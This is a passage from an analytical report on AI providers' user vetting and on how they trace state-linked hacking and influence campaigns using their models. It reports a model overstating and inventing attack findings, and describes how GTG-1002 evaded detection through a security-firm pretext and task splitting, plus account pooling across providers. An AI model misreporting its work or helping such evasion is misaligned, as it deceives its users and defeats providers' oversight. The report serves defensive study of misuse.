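This comes to about 2.5% for 25 people, 7% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, but the calculation explains why Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers and requires background checks. It also shows the weakness of the check in Litan's example, which verifies only the organisation.

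Cloud platforms complicate identity checks because the platform, rather than the model's developer, may hold the customer's account. In April 2026, OpenAI warned that it may know less about the user, the setting and the purpose when requests arrive through another company's platform, and that it might limit access there. By August, it was offering both Daybreak levels through Amazon's Bedrock service (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Anthropic has cloud customers link their cloud accounts to an Anthropic account and apply to Anthropic directly, so it can vet them itself.

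Anthropic normally requires human review of automated flags, but Bedrock does not yet support it, so the company admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from data retention. These may well be its most trusted customers, but they are harder to monitor because its staff can't go back and read their requests.

An approved customer may have customers of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid members to share their access without permission, but both have set up ways to permit it. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models. Anthropic considers applications from firms whose staff use Claude to do security work for clients, as long as the clients receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. It has also begun to accept some defensive products, but not ones that let customers write their own prompts. Anthropic's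 limits keep unvetted people from directing the model, which makes them a better safeguard than trusting the approved firm to choose its clients well.

Vetting can't reach people who download a model and run it on their own computers, because they need no account and nobody can ban them. Like refusals, it therefore prevents little harm when a downloadable model would work just as well. That is probably true for writing a phishing email but may not be for carrying out an advanced cyberattack. A vetting rule for cloud companies could reach some people who rent powerful computers to run large downloaded models, but not those who own suitable computers.

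### Privacy

Many people don't want to show an AI company their passport. When Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, some users worried that the company would store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. People often tell chatbots about their health, their work or their politics, and an ID check attaches a legal name to those conversations.

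Anthropic replies that it does not train its models on the data, and that Persona holds the IDs and selfies while Anthropic looks at them only when needed, for example to review an appeal. It also says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, although the same page allows Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic will also hand over data in response to valid legal demands, as is normal for any company. This matters to a dissident or a journalist's source, who may have more reason than most to avoid leaving a record.

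The privacy-preserving credentials mentioned earlier could reduce this problem and keep much of the benefit of linkage, if they showed that a customer had no other account. Customers would be less accountable, because the provider could ban them but not identify them to the police.

### Who gets turned away

Independent researchers have the most trouble producing the evidence that providers want. OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's two higher tiers don't accept individuals. In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that organisations need a business or enterprise agreement to request the model, while academic laboratories at American universities can use a special plan. A scientist working on Lassa fever in Nigeria would need an organisation with such an agreement, even though vetted access is meant to allow this kind of work.

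Nationality can also block access. OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, asks whether a Russian passport rules someone out even if they live elsewhere. Russians who have left the country may include people no one would want to exclude. A rule based on documents is easy to apply but can't take that into account.

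Identity checks also wrongly reject some honest people. *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)* reports that a developer uploaded an ID, took a selfie and saw a message that the check had succeeded, and that OpenAI then rejected the application without offering another attempt. This is one person's account, but OpenAI confirms that its staff cannot override a result or explain a particular decision, so an applicant may have no way to correct an error. Anthropic allows several attempts at its ID check and then offers a form for contacting its staff. Applicants it refuses for the cyber programme can try again after seven days.

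OpenAI has made at least one larger mistake. It withdrew Daybreak Blue access from a group of individual accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked the affected people to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. The company doesn't say how many accounts were in the group or what the fault was, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault had let in people who should have failed verification.

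Large companies find vetting easier because they have registered addresses, security certificates, lawyers who can review an indemnity, and staff to fill in the forms. They may also get the strongest models first, as Project Glasswing's members did. If attackers shift to organisations that can't get the same help, vetted access could leave small hospitals and water companies relatively worse off.

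In September 2026, OpenAI responded to this objection by promising $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, along with training and support, for defenders such as water systems, local governments, community banks and volunteer software maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the subsidies will begin in the United States and that OpenAI intends to extend them to partner countries. The subsidies should help organisations that can pass the checks but can't afford the service. They don't help researchers who are excluded because of the country that issued their passport. Providers also point out that people who fail the checks can still use the ordinary models, which is a fair reply for most work but not for the tasks that made them apply.

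Even a good check can turn away many honest people for each malicious one it stops. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and the check passes 90% of honest applicants and 10% of malicious ones. It stops 90 malicious applicants and turns away 9,990 honest ones, or 111 for each malicious applicant stopped. About 1 in 9,000 of those who pass is malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all applicants. Turning away that many honest people may be justified for a model that can break into a power grid, but not for a better coding assistant.

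The number of applicants who fail these checks is not public. OpenAI reported in September that thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but not how many had applied, given up or failed. Anthropic publishes its target times for reviewing applications, from two days for Defense Access to two weeks for Red Team Access, but no rejection rate for either. It says Red Team Access reviews are running late because of high demand.

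## State-linked cyber operations and how investigators trace them

Identity checks rarely stop a government's hackers, who can use false papers, a shell company or a stolen API key. A provider has to infer who is behind such an account from what the account does. "State-linked" is a loose term that can mean the people involved work for a government, that a government pays them through a contractor, or only that a government would welcome the results. A provider can ban hackers without knowing which of these applies, because hacking breaks its rules whoever does it, but knowing helps it decide whom to warn and anticipate what the group may try next.

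### From a lead to a ban

Leads for an investigation can come from many places. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean campaign that infects software developers' computers through fake job offers. In October 2024 its operators opened four Claude accounts, using network addresses and domains that outside researchers had already tied to the campaign. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts before anyone sent a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two.

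Other leads take more work. Anthropic started from public reporting, then exchanged information privately with partners, and found many accounts belonging to North Koreans who hold remote jobs under false identities. Clio, the clustering system described earlier, led it to a Russian-speaking malware developer. Anthropic's staff also searched for suspicious activity themselves and found a Chinese group that was attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. That campaign lasted nine months, which suggests the automated checks of the time were poor at recognising it.

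Investigators then read the account's history to establish what the user wanted, what the model did and who the victims might be. They look for connected accounts and compare their findings with outside evidence, such as other companies' reports and "indicators of compromise" (the addresses, domains and file fingerprints that an attack leaves behind). In the malware developer's case, samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The developer may have uploaded them as a test, but the match showed that someone had copied the code out of the conversation.

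Investigators then make an attribution, a judgement about who is responsible, ideally with a stated level of confidence. In intelligence work, "high confidence" usually describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning. It does not stand for a particular percentage, and a high-confidence judgement can be wrong.

A provider can ban accounts before it finishes investigating. When Anthropic investigated the Chinese group GTG-1002 in September 2025, it spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data. After an investigation, the provider changes its detection to recognise similar activity sooner. The North Korean job fraud, for example, led Anthropic to improve its tools for storing known indicators and matching them with activity on its platform.

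### What each kind of evidence is worth

As with evidence of malice, a sign carries more weight the better it distinguishes the suspected group from everyone else. The weights below are rough because they depend on the case.

| Evidence | What it can suggest | Why it can mislead | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Where a person comes from | Spies, criminals and students share languages, and models translate | Low |
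| Working hours | A time zone and an office routine | Many countries share a time zone, and software runs all night | Low |
| Targets | Who would want the results | Criminals may steal the same data to sell | Moderate |
| Infrastructure shared with a known group | A link to earlier attacks | Groups can rent or hijack the same servers | High if few others could have used it |
| Statements meant to persuade the model | An employer or a purpose | Attackers lie | Low |
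| Details revealed during ordinary work | A name, a location or a customer | People can plant false clues, though it takes effort | Often high |

As in the biology cases, some of these signs overlap. A Russian speaker is more likely than most people to work Moscow hours, so an investigator who has already used the language as evidence learns little from the hours. In the Vietnamese case, Anthropic cited the group's use of Chinese, its methods, and targets that matched China's interests in Southeast Asia. These signs fit a Chinese state group, but they would also fit a Chinese-speaking freelancer who sold access to any buyer.

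The North Korean workers' questions exposed their false identities. Anthropic's simulated examples of their requests include asking which country a name comes from and what an Australian phone number looks like, which a real Australian applicant would hardly need to ask. The requests are good evidence of a false identity but weak evidence of nationality, so the link to North Korea had to come from other evidence.

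### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 hid its purpose by posing as a security firm running defensive tests and by splitting its attacks into tasks that looked harmless. Its software gave these tasks to several copies of Claude, none of which was given the whole plan. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The pretext and the task splitting therefore delayed detection until the pattern across many requests became clear.

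The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Investigators had to be careful when counting successes because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. A provider's records show what the model reported to its users, so investigators still need to check any claim of success in them, preferably with the supposed victim.

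Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter account. In one of the full report's two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples.

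The percentage depends on what counts as work. Choosing a government ministry as a target takes a moment but determines the rest of the operation, while a model can spend hours on a search that finds nothing. The estimate is useful for describing how little the attackers had to type, and it also explains why their traffic was so conspicuous. The traffic was clearly automated, because no person could have made several requests a second for long. But its speed didn't show malice, since programmers with honest projects also leave coding agents running.

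### What outsiders could check

Anthropic attributed GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but its published report gives no evidence linking the group to China, so other investigators cannot test the attribution. The report also names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, so security teams cannot use it to search their own systems for traces of the attack. These omissions are a serious problem, especially since the report recommends that companies defend themselves with AI, which Anthropic sells.

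Anthropic's summary originally stated that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. An outside reader could not have worked out the right figure from the published evidence.

Some of the silence has reasonable explanations. Anthropic told authorities and industry partners about the attack, and shared information with affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. Victims may not want to be named, and a full account of the attribution could help the group avoid detection next time. The attackers also relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces than custom-made ones. Anthropic could still have described the general kinds of evidence behind the attribution, as it had three months earlier in the Vietnamese case.

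Anthropic's September 2026 report was more open, with indicators that security teams can use and detailed analysis of several campaigns (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). David Agranovich, a former US National Security Council official who now works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop publishing such cases unless someone rewards or requires disclosure. His concern is a reason not to punish a company for admitting misuse, but it does not excuse leaving out evidence when the company publicly accuses a state.

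### GTG-20006 and Midnight Blizzard

The Russian espionage case in that report is much easier to compare with outside evidence. Anthropic found that the group it calls GTG-20006 had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. One member was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

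The group's targets and its interest in them are more informative than its name and language, because many Russian-speaking criminals also use aliases. The group stole the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone components and spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system. It also copied Russian and Ukrainian conversations from victims' messaging accounts and targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Such patient work on military technology fits espionage better than extortion, although a criminal could also try to sell all this material.

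Some of the group's targets are less clear evidence of state espionage. The group took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa and targeted a Southeast Asian government body concerned with shipping. An intelligence service may well be interested in both, but so might someone who trades in stolen data.

The best outside evidence concerns the group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic saw the group break into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi, which let it redirect travellers to its own servers. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) had described the same campaign in July and attributed it to Storm-2945, which Microsoft considers part of a larger Russian group called Midnight Blizzard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Targets Travelers via Captive Portals* reports that the American and British governments have attributed Midnight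 Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Microsoft acknowledged that the campaign also resembled an operation it had exposed in April, which was run by Forest Blizzard, another Russian group. It still attributed the campaign to Storm-2945 because, according to CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers*, Storm-2945 shared technical and operational characteristics with earlier Midnight Blizzard attacks. Two groups can use similar methods, especially after one has seen the other succeed, so an investigator needs a combination of traits that few groups share.

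Connecting a Claude account to the SVR therefore takes three judgements: that the account's user took part in the hotel campaign, that Storm-2945 ran the campaign, and that Storm-2945 belongs to a group controlled by the SVR. If each were 90% likely, given that the ones before it were right, the probability that all three are right would be

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The 90% figure is hypothetical, but it shows why an attribution can be less certain than any of its parts. Anthropic is suitably careful in describing its attribution as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. This is a weaker claim than the high confidence it expressed about GTG-1002, even though much more of the evidence on Midnight Blizzard is public. The match between Anthropic's attribution and Microsoft's counts as independent support only to the extent that Anthropic reached its view from its own records.

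GTG-20006's AI agents also checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. This made file fingerprints, a traditional kind of evidence, less useful, because an investigator who relies on them will lose track of a group that keeps changing its files. An AI provider has an advantage because the account that orders the changes can stay the same. The provider can also see the standing instructions behind the work, which the group's members edited to refine automated processes.

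### Students with a state's interests

GTG-10007 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a group is linked to a state. Anthropic traced it to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in the province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive cyber operations job at another, QiAnXin.

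The group targeted about 50 organisations around the world, including government agencies. It examined foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. It also ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to collect public material such as American military websites and government contract notices. Another automated process summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report. Anthropic considers this collection aligned with state intelligence priorities and calls the whole operation espionage, but it does not call the group state-sponsored.

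The students might have worked for a government contractor, collected material in the hope of selling it later, or built a portfolio to impress job interviewers. The public military documents don't show which explanation is right, because anyone who wanted to interest a Chinese intelligence customer would choose the same subjects as the customer's own staff.

The group's choice of victims makes it harder to tell whether its members are official spies. According to Anthropic, they carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, although their automated systems targeted organisations worldwide. Hacking companies at home could get them in trouble with the police, which weakens the case that they work for the state. However, a domestic security agency may also want access to Chinese companies. According to the same report, the group also retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast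 Asian government agency, presumably through an automated process without a person directing each step.

Working hours would help little in tracing this group, since its collection and research systems kept running while their owners were away. The personal details are much better evidence of who the members are, but they reveal much less about whom the members worked for. An internship at a security company cannot establish that the company or the government directed any of the group's activity.

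Short accounts tend to leave out uncertainty about who took part in an operation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes an operation run by two Chinese undergraduates, whereas Anthropic identified two undergraduates among several people. The published evidence doesn't show whether the unidentified members included a contractor or an official, but if they did, describing the operation as a student project would be badly misleading.

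### How Google starts from known groups

Google often starts with hacking groups it already knows and looks for them among the users of Gemini. Its threat intelligence staff follow many such groups through attacks on customers and investigations at hacked companies. In these cases, investigators have already identified the group and need to find out what it wanted from the model.

Investigators can connect requests to an AI model with later attacks. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a group it calls UNC6418 had used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, the group targeted all those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. A complete match like that is strong evidence of what the requests were for, but it does not indicate the group's nationality. Google listed the group as unattributed.

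A second case was less conclusive. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to gather information on people in Pakistan and elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group did not see Temp.HEX attack the people it had researched, but Temp.HEX soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign. A known espionage group would be expected to research its usual targets, so Google's interpretation of the requests depended largely on what it already knew about the group.

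Without that knowledge, many of the requests would look innocent. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters asked about defence companies, technical job roles and salaries, as a real recruiter would. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that this activity blurs the line between professional research and preparation for an attack.

Google's approach works best for groups it already knows. A new group, or a known one that has changed its accounts and servers, may go unnoticed until it attacks someone Google can observe. Anthropic can find new groups such as GTG-10007 by searching its own traffic, but its investigators then have much less outside information about the group's history.

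In February, three months after Anthropic exposed GTG-1002, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state groups achieve capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat, though it described growing interest in AI agents. By May, it was reporting a shift towards agents that carry out several stages of an attack. It said a suspected Chinese group had used such agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them.

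The May findings make Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 more plausible, because another company saw similar methods, but they do not confirm that case or its attribution. Google also found Chinese-linked groups pooling accounts from several providers or registering new ones automatically, which makes them harder for any single provider to track.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what is typical, so Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the actions in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 distinct methods.

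Users of 560 accounts (67.3%) sought help developing malware. Far fewer used Claude after breaking into a network. Users of 54 accounts (6.5%), for example, used it to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so these percentages do not describe all cyber misuse of Claude. Malware may also be easier for a provider to recognise than a request that resembles routine network administration.

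Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Many traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. The researchers added them so that cases missing one factor would still receive a score. In their example, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a dangerous program while experimenting. That user has no malicious intent but could still receive a high score, so the score measures concern and shouldn't be used to measure intent.

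Technical skill was a weak predictor of the rest of the score. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total and compared it with what remained, the correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The number of methods was an equally weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Whether people used the chat app, the API or Anthropic's coding tool made no detectable difference.

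In the researchers' view, orchestration distinguished the riskiest users, meaning how they connected the model to tools and had it carry out one stage of an attack after another. GTG-1002 used 30 methods and scored the maximum of 100. The median account used 16 methods, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The 54 accounts that moved through victims' networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

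This conclusion is reasonable but has weaker support than the result about skill. The MITRE catalogue has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it directly across the 832 accounts. They relied instead on GTG-1002 and on methods that tend to accompany hands-on attacks. The result is also partly a product of the scoring, because a user who hands more of an attack to the model will tend to get a higher score for the model's contribution.

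The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also found users with little or moderate skill asking for help with both preparing and carrying out attacks. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to look for the methods that high-scoring users tend to use, and is developing ways to detect orchestration.

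### Sophistication as a sign of a state

According to CyberScoop, investigators for decades took a sophisticated attack as a sign of a government and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. This reasoning was sound when only governments could easily pay for large teams of specialists. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal of who is responsible, because an AI model can supply much of the labour and knowledge those teams provided.

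If AI makes more groups capable of sophisticated campaigns, sophistication can lose most of its value as evidence that a state is responsible, even if state groups remain more capable on average. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is one state group for every 20 others, and that half the state groups and 1% of the others can run a sophisticated campaign. Seeing such a campaign multiplies the odds that a state is responsible by 50, from 1:20 to 50:20, a probability of about 71%. If AI raises the two shares to 60% and 20%, the same observation multiplies the odds by only three, and the probability is about 13%.

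Two cases from 2026 support the change. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first attack code it believed someone had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Criminals were planning to use it. In the other case, GTG-50029, the hacktivist who broke into at least 14 organisations while working alone, chose political targets that might also have interested a foreign government. An investigator who relied on the apparent skill and the choice of targets could easily have blamed a state.

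Writing style in malware is also becoming less useful for identifying its authors. Google was highly confident that a model had helped with the criminals' code, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Such features can show that someone used AI, but not who. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that attribution becomes harder when code reflects a model's style instead of its author's.

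The evidence doesn't justify ignoring skill altogether. The 832-account study compared skill with risk and did not test whether skilled users were more likely to work for governments. Anthropic deliberately chose unusual cases for its case studies, so they can't show how many ordinary criminals now run campaigns like these. A lack of skill can also be a clue to who is behind an operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that one person or a small group with limited experience was probably behind a malware project, because the project relied on the chat service Discord and because a single account repeatedly uploaded samples for testing.

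## State-linked influence operations

Influence operations are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The people who run them usually hide who they are, who directs them, or that they are working together. The comments and articles they produce are often lawful, and honest people write the same things. This makes political writing much harder to judge than hacking, which breaks a provider's rules whoever does it.

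OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who generated comments saying that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. They posted the comments with links to genuine news stories. Many Americans share the concern. If 10,000 honest people and 20 hidden campaigners asked a chatbot to help them make this complaint, a classifier that recognised the argument perfectly would flag 500 honest people for each campaigner.

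Investigators look for evidence of deception: coordinated accounts presented as unrelated, invented authors, and documents in which the people running a campaign describe it to one another.

### Coordination and invented people

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind some 70 fake news sites, made them look like independent local newsrooms with their own reporters and X accounts. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X promoted them. Any one article could have come from an ordinary partisan website, so Anthropic found better evidence by comparing articles. The agency had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which a partisan website has little reason to do. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic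 Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Newspapers that use the same news agency also publish near-identical articles within minutes of each other, but they usually credit the agency and have real reporters, whereas LKM invented its reporters. LKM also registered the sites from France within ten weeks and hosted them together, so Anthropic could trace them to a single account. The sites carried 318 articles about Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government's position. Although the evidence against LKM is strong, Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the articles and found no sign that a government had directed the work.

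The election platform aimed at Malaysia had a more plausible cover story, because a company that fights disinformation has good reason to study fake accounts, though not to run about a thousand of them. The platform's users could set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The platform also used census and electoral data to target voters on race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its documents described a "military-grade" system for political operations.

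Anthropic reports clear links to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company that sold access to the platform. The customer is again uncertain, because a request can help the prime minister without coming from him or his party. The people behind the platform tried to win a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they succeeded.

A simple search can sometimes expose an invented author. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote articles criticising Ukraine and the West for African news websites. Many appeared under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database, and his photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The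 user also passed on a manager's instructions in Russian, which are better evidence of a Russian operation than the opinions in the articles.

### What people tell their managers

People who run covert influence operations report on their work to their managers. If they use a model to write those reports, the provider can read an account of the campaign meant only for insiders. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an early example. The operators of a Chinese campaign that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they had set up the operation. Their social media activity closely matched the procedures in the review.

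OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user it links to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user regularly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included accusing her of far-right leanings and sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents.

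ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on a campaign that followed five of the plan's six themes, so the campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned about the campaign only because the user wanted help wording the report.

The report named a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found a few posts from late October on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, with memes on some of the same themes. This match is strong evidence because the phrase was not quite idiomatic Japanese and an outsider would have been unlikely to know about the campaign. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had only 108 views.

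Some other matches are less convincing. The user wrote that staff had spread fake obituaries and gravestone photos of Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had described such a campaign in 2023, so anyone who had read its report could have made the same claim. OpenAI could not check claims about offline events, including one that Chinese staff had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident.

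OpenAI does not explain how it connected the user with law enforcement, but there is some outside support for the connection. The ChatGPT user referred to a website by an unusual name, "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had already tied in 2024 to a Chinese influence network known as Spamouflage. In 2023, Meta had attributed that network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

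A campaign's internal reports are better evidence of its aims than of its results, because their writers want credit. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian campaign whose managers asked ChatGPT to find incidents in Latin America that they could claim as their own work, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. An Iranian campaign in the same report used a deceptive calculation to measure its impact on social media. A provider that believed such documents would greatly overstate the threat and help the campaigners impress their superiors.

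Admissions of failure are more believable than claims of success, because people seldom invent bad results for their managers. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the Takaichi campaign within days.

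Even when a provider can see that an operation's goal was achieved, something else may have caused it. The user claimed that thousands of false complaints had led X to restrict the account of Hui Bo, another critic. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account, but could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints.

### The fake institute

Some campaigns hide behind an organisation instead of fake individuals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Users in Russia had ChatGPT write social media posts promoting the institute's website, and told it to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. That instruction is harder to explain innocently than a request for natural English, which an honest publicist might make.

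The institute's articles and country reports were not made with ChatGPT. OpenAI found the website through the promotional posts and then had to investigate it much as a journalist would. It checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online, sometimes credited to the wrong author. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The Council on Foreign Relations found at least three of its current and former experts on the institute's list, none of whom had heard of the institute.

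The website also ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. A report on Germany referred to what Germans call the traffic-light coalition as the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase probably came from a machine translation of a Slavic text.

OpenAI considers it very likely that the accounts it banned originated in Russia. It is less clear who ran the institute. A dishonest or careless publisher of any nationality could have copied the articles, and a Russian speaker living in Israel could have made the mistranslation. OpenAI also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia, and its report includes no response from the institute. These people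 may have taken part in the deception, or they may have been misled too.

### Staff who do not know whom they work for

The Social Research Center, which OpenAI described in October 2026, presented itself as a research organisation studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, it published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Checking for copied articles would therefore not have exposed it. The center's local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently in good faith. A fictitious manager called Mia Clark hired, paid and directed them, which is why OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark".

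The employees were in a similar position to most scientists at Biopreparat. If an employee had asked ChatGPT to edit an interview, a monitor would have seen someone doing research, and an identity check would have confirmed that they were a researcher.

OpenAI could investigate the centre's real purpose because the people in charge used ChatGPT too. According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, their reports discussed salaries, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled the centre rather than just watching it or working for it. Payroll is good evidence of control, since few outsiders would have reason to write about it. If the managers hadn't used ChatGPT for this administrative work, OpenAI might have had only the fake documents and audio scripts they also made with it.

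The group's members also posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. By the group's own account, some schools complied and sent back photographs. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events then appeared in Peruvian and Polish media, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of the Polish articles.

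The Dark Clark accounts appeared to be based in Russia and mostly used Russian. OpenAI did not attribute them to a particular organisation, but it saw possible connections with Politology, a reported successor to the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group (Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). One reason was that the users asked about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology's employees might do that, but so might competitors or people looking for a job there.

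Anthropic has firmer evidence of Politology's involvement in the Central African Republic. After the tip from All Eyes on Wagner, it investigated a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who used Claude to produce scripts and posts for the radio station Lengo Songo. Most of the material read like a local journalist's work. All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017, and its reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic concluded that the user was Politology's local media coordinator and that the Russian state directed the operation.

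The user's staff documents support that conclusion. Claude drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and wrote criteria for scoring employees' articles. The people running the operation did the scoring themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. Unlike the researchers in Latin America, employees who signed these contracts would have known that Russia had some part in the station, though perhaps not which organisation was in charge.

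In the Iranian campaign, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", editors unknowingly helped. Seven invented journalists pitched articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of them. ChatGPT improved the articles and drafted the pitches. A freelance writer might use ChatGPT the same way, so this use would have been weak evidence without the false identities. One of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be American, but Instagram's public account information placed him in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

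OpenAI traced the accounts to Iran but did not identify the people or organisation responsible, though it thought the work looked like that of a hired company.

### Contractors and their clients

Even when investigators know which company for hire ran a campaign, they may find it difficult to tell whether a state directed it. A government may have dictated every message or only asked for better publicity, or the company may have produced the propaganda on its own in the hope of selling it. All three can leave the same traces in a provider's records.

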